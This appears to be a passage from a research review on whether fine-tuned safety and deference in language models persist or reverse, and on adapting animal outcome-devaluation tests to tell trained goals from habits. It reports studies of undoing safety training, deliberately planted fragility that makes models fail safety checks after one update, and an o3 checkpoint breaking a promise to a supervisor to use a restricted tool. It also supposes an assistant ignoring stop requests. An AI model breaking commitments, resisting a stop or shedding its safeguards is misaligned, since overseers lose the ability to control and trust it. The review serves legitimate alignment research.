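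Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset i changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

(size of dataset i) × (change in KL divergence from dataset i) ≈ constant

If the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. Springs in series behave similarly, with the stiffest stretching least. However, the theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets at once, whereas developers train on them one after another, so it is weak evidence about actual fine-tuning.

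Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also used different texts, and the earlier checkpoints' responses may just have been more predictable, which would lower the loss without making the change easier to reverse.

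The second experiment is more convincing. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training started the second with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Starting higher could explain the faster fall, but not the lower end point. This rebound was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training.

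### Training forward, back and forward again

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) added a third stage to this design in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They took pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B and first trained them briefly to follow instructions.

1. In the forward stage, they trained the model towards a trait.
2. In the reverse stage, they trained it on opposed or unrelated data.
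3. In the re-exposure stage, they took a reversed checkpoint whose score matched the precursor's and trained it on the first stage's data again.

The traits were safety, emergent misalignment, and positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. Sentiment serves as the harmless comparison.

In the reverse stage, every trait quickly returned to its baseline, no matter how long the forward stage had lasted. Misaligned models were as fragile as safe ones, and a few training steps on good advice removed most of the misalignment. Sentiment also reverted, so the fragility isn't specific to safety training.

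The ratio of reversal steps to training steps can differ between two equally fragile changes. Suppose 60 steps undo an assistant's deference whether developers trained it for 200 steps or 1,000. The ratio is 0.3 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Developers should report both step counts as well as the ratio.

### Why narrow training gives way faster

Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how the share of aligned responses, S, changes in supervised fine-tuning. In the simplest case, each response is a single token and training on one token doesn't directly affect the scores of others. The change in S is then proportional to

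S(1 − S) · [ (a − b)·p − S·Σaᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σbᵢ² ]

Here a and b are the model's token distributions within its aligned and non-aligned responses, and p is the distribution in the training data. The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is positive if the data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its non-aligned ones. The remaining terms are the rebound force.

The rebound occurs because supervised fine-tuning lowers each token's score in proportion to its current probability, while raising the scores of the tokens in the data. Suppose a model gives the same refusal 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100 harmful answers. The squared shares of the answers within each group then sum to 1 for refusals (Σaᵢ²) and 0.01 for harmful answers (Σbᵢ²), so the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = −0.899. If the model instead chooses evenly among ten refusals,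 Σaᵢ² falls to 0.1 and the force weakens to −0.089, about a tenth as strong.

To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on refusals with four levels of variety, from one fixed sentence to responses rewritten in ten styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster when further trained on either harmful answers or Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The result fits the formula, but the researchers had also used Alpaca for the initial instruction training, so it was not really unrelated data. Training on it again could have moved the models back towards the precursor.

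The formula doesn't refer to the precursor, so it can explain why a strongly trained state gives way, but not why the model should return to where it started. The forces were too difficult to measure directly in models of this size, so the experiments test only the formula's qualitative predictions.

### Behavioural reversal is not erasure

In the re-exposure stage, the models scored within 0.5 percentage points of their precursors on safety and sentiment, and within 3 on misalignment. But those with a longer forward stage relearned the trait faster, whether it was safety, misalignment or either kind of sentiment.

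Huang and colleagues also found traces of the first training before the third stage began. For Gemma-2-2B, they measured the average log-probability per token of the safe answers from the forward stage. In one series of runs, it was −1.376 in the precursor, −1.152 in the model reversed after 128 forward steps, and −1.041 in the model reversed after 1,024. In the 1,024-step case, each token was still about 40% more likely than in the precursor (by the geometric mean), although the model behaved no more safely.

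The reverse stage may have contributed to this, since it used answers to the same kind of prompt. Putting a precursor through the reverse stage alone would show how much it contributed. The difference between models with short and long forward stages is better evidence of a lasting trace, because all of them went through the reverse stage.

A model's score can return to baseline while its responses remain different. For example, a model might refuse a fifth of requests both before training and after reversal, but phrase its refusals differently afterward. With further training on the new phrasing, it would then learn that phrasing faster than the original model would. Similarly, small models studied by Jain and colleagues relearned an old ability faster than controls did.

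Developers who retrain a misaligned model until it passes their tests can't assume they have erased the misalignment, because a small amount of bad data might bring it back faster than it first developed.

### Repair from a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reversed harmful fine-tuning by training on a single example for ten epochs (passes through the data). The example paired a general request for help evading security with a short refusal. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

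| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair took no more than ten epochs whether the harmful dataset had 10, 100 or 1,000 examples. It also had little effect on useful skills. A Llama model trained on a mixture of database queries and harmful examples scored 97.3 on the queries before repair and 97.1 after.

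Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to select the example from 256 candidates. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, three general refusals each reduced the success rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. For GPT-4.1, they used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

The repair left all three models in the table safer than they were originally. It may have made them more willing to refuse in general. Database queries are a weak test of this, and harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better one.

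The researchers' explanation is that the gradient from one refusal has low rank and points in much the same directions as the average gradient from many. The strongest 20 directions held 86% to 95% of its energy. But any single short example should produce a low-rank gradient, because each token adds at most one direction to a matrix's gradient. The overlap with the average gradient, 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, is more informative. Measuring the same overlap for a harmless example of the same length would show how much of it is specific to safety.

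### Damage from unrelated training

Training on harmless data can also weaken safety, sometimes abruptly. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proposed a quartic law to explain this, based on three conditions:

1. Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in the space of weights.
2. The first gradient of the new task almost entirely avoids those directions.
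3. The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training towards them.

Let γ be the strength of this bending and t the training time. The movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is then at least about γt²/2. The loss of safety is at least half the square of this movement:

safety loss ≥ ½ · (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16, so damage that is invisible after 100 steps could be serious after 300.

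The law applies only early in training, where its derivation has a weak point. The theorem behind the law has an error term that grows with the cube of the distance the weights have moved, so roughly as t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound is informative only if the actual error is much smaller than the theorem allows.

Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires, but their main experiments did not test the fourth-power curve. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far an update lies along those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but with LoRA it showed no clear relation to the damage.

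The quartic law predicts that unrelated training does damage slowly at first and then faster, while Huang and colleagues' formula predicts a rebound force that acts from the first step. Developers should measure the deferential assistant repeatedly during unrelated training, because a test after 50 steps could miss most of the eventual damage.

### Training that makes reversal harder

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether broader training makes good behaviour last longer. They rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, in realistic conversations across twelve domains. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data.

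They then fine-tuned this model and a baseline to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Evaluation | Fall in baseline | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

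The trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour. The main weakness is that the baseline was a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. For most of their other comparisons, Jagadeesh and colleagues used a properly matched control, a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced the same resistance.

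The test of resistance to harmful prompts did include the matched control. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score fell by 0.119 after trait training and by 0.251 in the control. This is evidence that training on the traits specifically made the models more resistant to the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the change would also withstand changes to the weights.

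The fine-tuning experiment measured the damage from a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show how much training it would take to reverse the change. None of the five evaluations specifically tested corrigibility, so we don't know how well that trait survived.

### Models that learn at different speeds

One model may lose a behaviour faster than another because it learns everything faster. Schulz (2026) showed in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* that this general learning speed, called plasticity, can depend on how a model earned its earlier rewards.

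Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game with two button presses. In each pair, one copy's rewards depended on its answers. The other was yoked to it, receiving the first copy's rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task. The copies that had controlled their rewards improved by 4.02 percentage points more on average, and were ahead in all eight pairs.

The copies in each pair had practised different answers, which could explain part of the gap. In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a rule. That copy gained 8.67 points more on a new task, and the effect appeared in all 16 pairs.

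Test scores would not have revealed the difference in learning speed, because the faster learners started with lower scores on two of the four targets in the first experiment. The evidence comes from small models and simple games, but the same problem could affect any comparison of how quickly training can be reversed. If the deferential assistant loses its trained behavior in 60 steps and another model in 120, the assistant may just learn twice as fast. Developers can check this by measuring how quickly both models learn a new, neutral task.

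Models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same update. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The product of the weights is 1 if both are 1, and also if w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. But a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so the output moves about 50 times as far in the second case. Schulz standardised the scale of the trained weights before the new task to rule out this kind of difference.

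In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used a more general version of this idea to prove that no amount of testing a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update. They also trained language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, to pass standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty but fail them after one gradient step on harmless instructions. After that step, the models answered harmful requests, revealed supposedly unlearned information and gave false answers.

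The researchers created this fragility deliberately, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* leaves open whether it also arises in ordinary training. But the result means that developers can't estimate from behaviour alone how much further training would reverse a change. They have to train a copy of the model and see how its behaviour changes.

### Interpreting a low reversal cost

If 60 steps of training in the opposite direction return the deferential assistant to its old stopping rate, the precursor's behaviour was still easy to recover. Similar training by someone else would probably remove the deference too, which matters if the developers release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

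Reversing deference training in only 60 steps doesn't show that the training left the model's representations unchanged, because those steps may have changed them back. It also doesn't show that the training had narrow effects. Emergent misalignment affects behaviour across many subjects, yet a few steps can remove most of it.

The amount of training needed to reverse the change doesn't show whether the assistant had learned a goal or a habit, and a large amount may only mean that the model learns slowly.

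Developers can learn more by training the reversed assistant to defer again. They should give the same training to a copy of the precursor that has had only the reversal training, and also train both models on a new, neutral task. If the reversed assistant learns to defer faster than the copy but learns the neutral task at the same speed, some effect of the original deference training remains.

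## How psychologists tell a goal from a habit

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that pressing brings, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Psychologists tell the two apart by outcome devaluation, in which they make the food worthless to the rat and see whether it stops pressing.

### The classic experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the other food. Researchers commonly create such an aversion by letting the animal eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When both groups could press the lever again but received no food, the group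 averse to the food it had earned pressed less.

Each part of the design rules out another explanation:

- The devaluation happens away from the lever, so the rats never experience a press followed by bad food. To press less, a rat has to combine two facts it learned separately: pressing brings this food, and this food is now bad.
- The control rats also acquire an aversion, so a general effect of nausea can't explain the difference between the groups.
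- The lever delivers no food in the test. If it did, the rats could learn from each unpleasant pellet that pressing no longer pays, and even a habit would weaken.
- After the test, pressing earns food again. Adams and Dickinson used this stage to confirm that the two aversions were equally strong.

As Smith and Graybiel (2014) recount in *Investigating habits*, Adams (1982) found that moderately trained rats worked less for a food once it was devalued, while rats trained long after they had learned the task kept working for it. Psychologists came to treat this persistence as the defining feature of a habit.

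Habits can also form without long training if food comes on a variable-interval schedule, where a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and the next lever press delivers it. If the average wait is 30 seconds, a rat gets about two rewards a minute whether it presses 20 times or 40, so pressing faster brings almost no extra food. On a ratio schedule, where food depends on the number of presses, doubling the presses doubles the food.

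### Associations and stored values

Dickinson (1985) and others explain these results with two kinds of association. A goal-directed action depends on an association between the response and its outcome, while a habit depends on one between a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, and the response. Food strengthens the stimulus–response association during training but is not part of it, so a later change in the food's value does not change the association.

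Reinforcement learning theory offers a computational version, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) review in *Predictive representations*. A model-based agent stores which outcomes each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. When it has to choose, it computes

value(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × worth(outcome)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A model-free agent stores only one number, Q, for each action. After each reward r, it moves that number a little towards r:

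Q(action) ← Q(action) + η × (r − Q(action))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Nothing in Q records what the reward was.

Suppose the left lever always gives a pellet worth 10, and the right lever always gives sugar water worth 6. After long training, both agents value the levers at 10 and 6. Then, away from the levers, an experimenter makes the pellets worthless.

| Agent | Left lever | Right lever | Choice |
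|---|---|---|---|
| Both, after training | 10 | 6 | Left |
| Model-based, after devaluation | 0 | 6 | Right |
| Model-free, after devaluation | 10 | 6 | Left |
| Model-free, after five worthless pellets (η = 0.1) | 5.9 | 6 | Right |

The model-based agent switches levers on its first choice, but the model-free agent switches only after five presses of the left lever have each produced a worthless pellet, lowering the lever's stored value to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9. So if the test delivered food, both agents would soon stop pressing the left lever.

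The agent still learns when the food is left out, because each unrewarded press lowers Q. But an unrewarded press lowers Q just as much for a control agent whose pellets are still worth 10, so a difference between the two agents at the start of the test can only come from what they learned beforehand.

Daw and colleagues (2005) used this framework to explain the effect of long training. They proposed that the brain runs both systems and follows whichever has the more certain estimate. The model-free system's stored values are unreliable at first, so the model-based system controls behavior early in training. The model-free system takes over once its values have settled.

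### The successor representation

An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning. With a successor representation, it stores how often it expects to visit each later state s′ after its current state s, giving less weight to visits further in the future. It combines these stored expectations, M, with the current reward R of each state:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

In the lever example, such an agent has stored that the left lever leads to pellets. Once pellets are worthless, the value of the left lever falls to zero at once, as it does for the model-based agent. But M is a stored summary, so it goes out of date if an action starts leading somewhere else.

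Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that tests for this difference. Participants learned that starting point A led through a middle step to $10, and that starting point B led through another middle step to $1. They then relearned only the second half of each route, which had changed in one of two ways. Either the two endpoints swapped rewards, or the rewards stayed in place but each middle step now led to the other route's endpoint. Both changes made B the better starting point.

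| Learner | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | B | B |
| Successor representation | B | A |
| Model-free | A | A |

People adapted to both changes but did better when the rewards had swapped than when the routes had, which suggests that they combine planning with stored predictions. But they might have learned about rewards faster than about routes, so the researchers also raised the reward of states that participants had learned to avoid. A successor representation learned under the old choices barely includes such states, and people did about as badly here as after the routes had swapped.

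Sensitivity to devaluation therefore shows that an action depends on the current value of its outcome, but not that the subject works out step by step how to reach that outcome.

### Contingency degradation

The other standard test keeps the value of the outcome and removes its dependence on the action. The strength of this dependence, or contingency, is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

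If food arrives in 10% of the seconds with a press and in none of the seconds without one, ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter then also delivers food in 10% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Food follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a goal-directed animal should stop.

After long training, animals adjust more slowly when their actions stop affecting the reward. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*. Their agent has two networks. One adapts quickly and chooses the actions, while a simpler one gradually learns to copy whatever the agent does most. Training penalises the first network for departing from the second. When pressing stopped affecting the reward early in training, the agent soon pressed less. After longer training, the simpler network slowed this change,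 and removing that network made the agent less persistent.

Unlike a devaluation test, contingency degradation requires the experimenter to keep delivering food, so the animal learns during the test. The experimenter could mistake a slow learner for an animal with a habit, so it helps to run both tests on the same animals.

### A current experiment with mice

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. They held each mouse's head still, which would let a microscope follow the same neurons for days. At first every press earned a reward, and then the mice moved to variable-interval schedules. One group spent two days on the final 30-second schedule and the other spent seven.

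For the devaluation test, each mouse could drink as much as it wanted of one flavour for 45 minutes, and then had the lever for 10 minutes without any reward. On one test day the flavour was the one it had worked for, and on another day it was the alternative. The alternative controlled for being full, because only the first flavour should make the mouse tired of the reward it had been earning. The researchers summarised the result as

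devaluation index = presses on devalued day / (presses on devalued day + presses on valued day)

A mouse that presses 20 times on the devalued day and 80 times on the valued day has an index of 0.2, and one that presses equally on both days has an index of 0.5. Among 27 mice, those with two days of training pressed much less on the devalued day (p < 0.0001), but those with seven days showed no reliable difference (p = 0.63).

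Manusky and colleagues also used a stricter version of the contingency test, called omission. The drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait, so pressing delayed the next drink. The mice with longer training pressed more and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a short test without rewards.

In a further experiment with 39 mice, the researchers used a drug to silence neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier lesion studies had linked to habits. With those neurons silenced, mice with seven days of training became sensitive to both devaluation and omission again. The 45 minutes of drinking reduced pressing in these mice, which answers the objection that it may have been too short to devalue the flavour. Some of the control mice also counted towards the first comparison, so the two experiments are not independent.

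### Five failures to train habits in people

The effect of long training has been much harder to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported it in 31 participants who pressed keys for snacks, and for years this was the only such result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five further attempts, the last two of them close replications of Tricomi's experiment.

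| Task | Participants | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 16 or 96 blocks |

In the shock task, the researchers devalued one outcome by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist, and training length made no significant difference. In the noise task, people trained for 48 trials adjusted somewhat less than those trained for 4, but people trained for 96 did not, so the effect did not grow with training as a habit would. In the coin task and the M&Ms and Fritos task, the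 data favoured the hypothesis that training had no effect by about four to one.

The participants may still have formed habits and overridden them. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people practised responses to four cues, two of which then required a different response. Those with more practice made more habitual errors, but only when they had very little time to prepare. De Wit and colleagues' coin task showed each cue for one second, which may have been long enough for people to override a habit. A sensitive response therefore shows that the behaviour was under goal-directed control during the test, but not whether a habit would appear under more time pressure.

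### When the outcome keeps its value

Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also repeated Tricomi's experiment. They too found no effect of training length, but most of their participants kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it. Both teams concluded that one day of training was enough to form habits.

In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who is full may want crisps for later, or assume that a good participant collects as many rewards as possible. Pressing for these reasons is goal-directed, but the test counts it as habit.

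They replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told the participants that one of the two would reduce their earnings. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behavior, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. The 71 included 77% of the students who trained for three days and 56% of those who trained for one, so more practice seems to have made people more goal-directed, if anything.

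People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant relative to the other one. The rank correlation between the change in behaviour and the success of the devaluation was 0.32, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the earlier teams' data.

These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation may explain only some of the apparent habits. The new experiment also changed the type of reward and devalued it through instructions instead of eating, without a comparison group that followed the old procedure. Still, the results undermine any claim of habit that relies on a group's average rating, because that average can fall sharply while some individuals want the outcome as much as ever.

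### Positive evidence for a habit

If an animal keeps responding after its reward has been successfully devalued, this shows only that devaluation did not change the response. Turner and Balleine (2023) argue in *Stimulus control of habits* that a confused animal, or one with impaired goal-directed control, would also keep responding. They therefore looked for direct evidence that a cue controlled the response.

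Researchers trained 20 rats with two levers and two cues, a steady light with noise and a flashing light with clicks. Both levers delivered the same sucrose pellets, but each worked during only one of the cues. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the pellets. In a test without food, rats with and without the aversion pressed at similar rates, and both groups strongly favoured the lever that matched the current cue.

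The rats couldn't have chosen the correct lever from a general expectation of pellets, because both levers and both cues had led to pellets. A rat that knew the left lever brings pellets during the clicks could have chosen correctly, but it would have pressed less once it disliked pellets. An association between each cue and its lever explains both results. When pellets returned in a later test, the rats with the aversion did press less, so the devaluation had worked.

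In a second experiment with 23 rats, one cue led to rewards on only half of its presentations in the last three training sessions. The aversion then reduced pressing during this unreliable cue but not during the reliable one. Since the same rats had the same aversion in both cases, a weak aversion is a poor explanation for why they kept pressing during the reliable cue.

Turner and Balleine say the rats may still have been pursuing a goal, one that the experiment never devalued. The nausea may have spoiled the taste of the pellets, but the rats may have been pressing to relieve their hunger. The drop in pressing during the unreliable cue makes this less likely.

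### Conditions for a valid test

Together, these experiments suggest seven conditions for a valid devaluation test:

1. The subject knows which action brings which outcome. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues checked this before the devaluation and excluded 16 of 123 people who failed.
2. The outcome has lost its value for each individual, and the subject has no other reason to obtain it. Researchers need to measure this separately from the action they are testing.
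3. A comparison outcome keeps its value. In the snack experiments, eating one food also made the other less appealing, and a person who wants neither will respond equally for both.
4. The subject can't learn from the devalued outcome during the test. The test is also short, because unrewarded responding soon declines for any outcome.
5. The subject responded often enough beforehand for a drop to be visible. Some participants in the money experiment never pressed for the devalued outcome in the test, yet the analysis put them in the less sensitive group because they had hardly pressed for it during training.
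6. The researchers report how much time the subject had to respond, and preferably compare short and long times.
7. A claim of habit includes evidence that a specific cue triggers the action. It also includes a case in which the same devaluation does change behaviour, such as the mice with two days of training or the rats' responses to the unreliable cue.

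## Running an outcome devaluation test on a fine-tuned model

To run a devaluation test on a language model, researchers have to decide what the outcome of the trained action is, how to make that outcome worthless, and how to stop the model from learning during the test. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version of the test for AI agents. It is meant for studying compulsive behaviour in people, but the same procedure can help show whether a fine-tuned model has learned a goal or a habit.

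### The protocol

1. Train the agent by consequences. It sees cues, responds and earns rewards, and no text in its input describes the behaviour that should result. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
2. Devalue the outcome. One way is to run a separate phase in which the outcome no longer earns any reward, with no announcement. The other is to tell the agent directly that the outcome has lost its value.
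3. Test the agent without feedback.
4. Test separately whether it knows which outcome each response earns.
5. Intervene on its internal workings and repeat the test.

The separate phase in step 2 should present the outcome without the trained action, as when rats eat the devalued food away from the lever. If the action is present too, even a habit will fade. The outcome must also be something the model can observe, such as a message that a reviewer has corrected an error. In reinforcement learning, the reward itself usually doesn't qualify, because it goes to the training algorithm and never appears in the model's input.

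A language model can learn through changes to its weights and from the text in its context. Testing it without feedback therefore requires freezing its weights and hiding the results of its actions from it.

### What internal interventions add

An agent can solve a simple devaluation task in many ways, so its behaviour alone says little about the mechanism. If it keeps responding for a worthless outcome, the link from cue to response may have become too strong (excess habit), or the agent may have only a weak record of which response earns which outcome (a goal-directed deficit). Schulz and Scheuber derived predictions from both accounts:

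| Test or intervention | Goal-directed deficit | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and extended training | Similar insensitivity after both | Insensitivity only after extended training |
| Test which outcome each response earns | Knowledge impaired | Knowledge intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Sensitivity does not return | Sensitivity returns |

The silencing test is the most informative because it changes the network without changing the input, so the model can't produce the effect by continuing a familiar text. In the two behavioural tests, a model could reproduce the textbook pattern without having a habit, because its training data includes writing about habits. Schulz and Scheuber recommend asking models from other developers to predict the behavioural results in advance, and giving little weight to any result they predict correctly.

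But silencing only works if the agent's habitual and goal-directed components can be separated. In mice, researchers already knew which brain region to silence, but in a language model they would first have to find the right pathway. They should also silence a random part of the network that is the same size as the pathway, and check that the agent still responds for outcomes that have kept their value. Otherwise, an agent too damaged to respond could seem to have regained its sensitivity to devaluation.

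Another control is the told copy, which is the model before fine-tuning with the training examples or a description of the training history in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. If it behaves differently, researchers still have to show on another task that it can use such a description.

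### The nearest published experiment

Searches of arXiv and the web up to early December 2026 found no study that ran the full test on a fine-tuned language model. Schulz and Scheuber only propose it. They also audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none used a told copy. More generally, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

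The closest experiment to an outcome devaluation test changes what a model believes about rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.

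In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Only the gap is informative. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its level before the extra fine-tuning, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), also describes a check on models with known dispositions. The researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's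 leadership. In short Python tasks, each version showed a large gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please.

This experiment is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation, because it changes which action earns the grader's approval, not how much that approval is worth. A devaluation version would let the same action keep earning approval but make the approval worth less, for example by using documents in which nobody uses the grader's scores any more.

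### When a devaluation message works as an instruction

The quickest way to devalue an outcome is to announce the change in the prompt, but the model may treat the announcement as a hint about what to do. For example, if a note says that nobody reviews stopped sessions, an assistant may ignore a stop request because it takes the note as an invitation to do so, regardless of how much it values a review.

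In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models can react very differently to valued outcomes and to instructions. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the outcomes.

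| Difference between the two prompts | Entries from the first prompt preferred | Model and task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| With or without a direct appeal for effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, even though the work clearly had room to improve. But the outcomes had little to do with the tasks, so the result may not apply to an outcome that normally follows from the action. The models did do worse when success would fund something harmful. Judges preferred those entries to ones written with no outcome at stake only 40.5% of the time.

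A better way to check that a devaluation has worked is to use a separate task in which the model has to give something up to obtain the outcome. Asking the model which outcome it prefers is a poor check.

A devaluation message can also reduce effort in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, told Gemini 2.0 Flash that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and its performance fell. They define goal-directedness as how much of its ability a model uses:

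goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure the blocks with a noisy instrument. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model builds 17 cm towers, but its measurements in a separate test are accurate enough for 19 cm. The model gained 2 of the 4 cm it could have gained over random, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. Most of the eight models tested scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they measured the blocks fewer times than when measuring was the only task.

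This score separates unwillingness from inability, which matters when a model fails to adjust to a devaluation because it can't work out the consequences. But it covers only goals stated in the prompt, not goals acquired in fine-tuning. Everitt and colleagues also found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which could be mistaken for persistence. Running each devaluation trial in a fresh session makes such loops less likely.

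The main control for instruction following is a second message of the same form that devalues the outcome of a different action. If both messages reduce the trained action equally, the cause is general discouragement. A third message that tells the model to stop the trained action, without changing its outcome, shows how much an instruction alone can reduce it. Researchers should also vary the wording, because *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) found that a model's internal signal for good and bad outcomes depended partly on how the text presented them.

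Højmark and colleagues devalued the outcome by training the model on documents instead of prompting it, partly because a model may treat a claim in its prompt as a test or as false. But training on documents changes the weights, which could weaken the trained behaviour whatever the documents say. The comparison model therefore needs the same amount of training on documents that devalue the other outcome.

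### What the precursor already values

A model may have been sensitive to outcomes before fine-tuning. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) tested GPT-3 on a text version of the two-step task, which separates model-based from model-free learning by having people make two linked choices before each reward. The results suggested that GPT-3 took a model-based approach. If a pre-trained model can already take this approach, a fine-tuned model that passes a devaluation test may only have kept an existing ability. Researchers need to run the same test on the precursor and the matched control, and attribute only the difference in results to the training.

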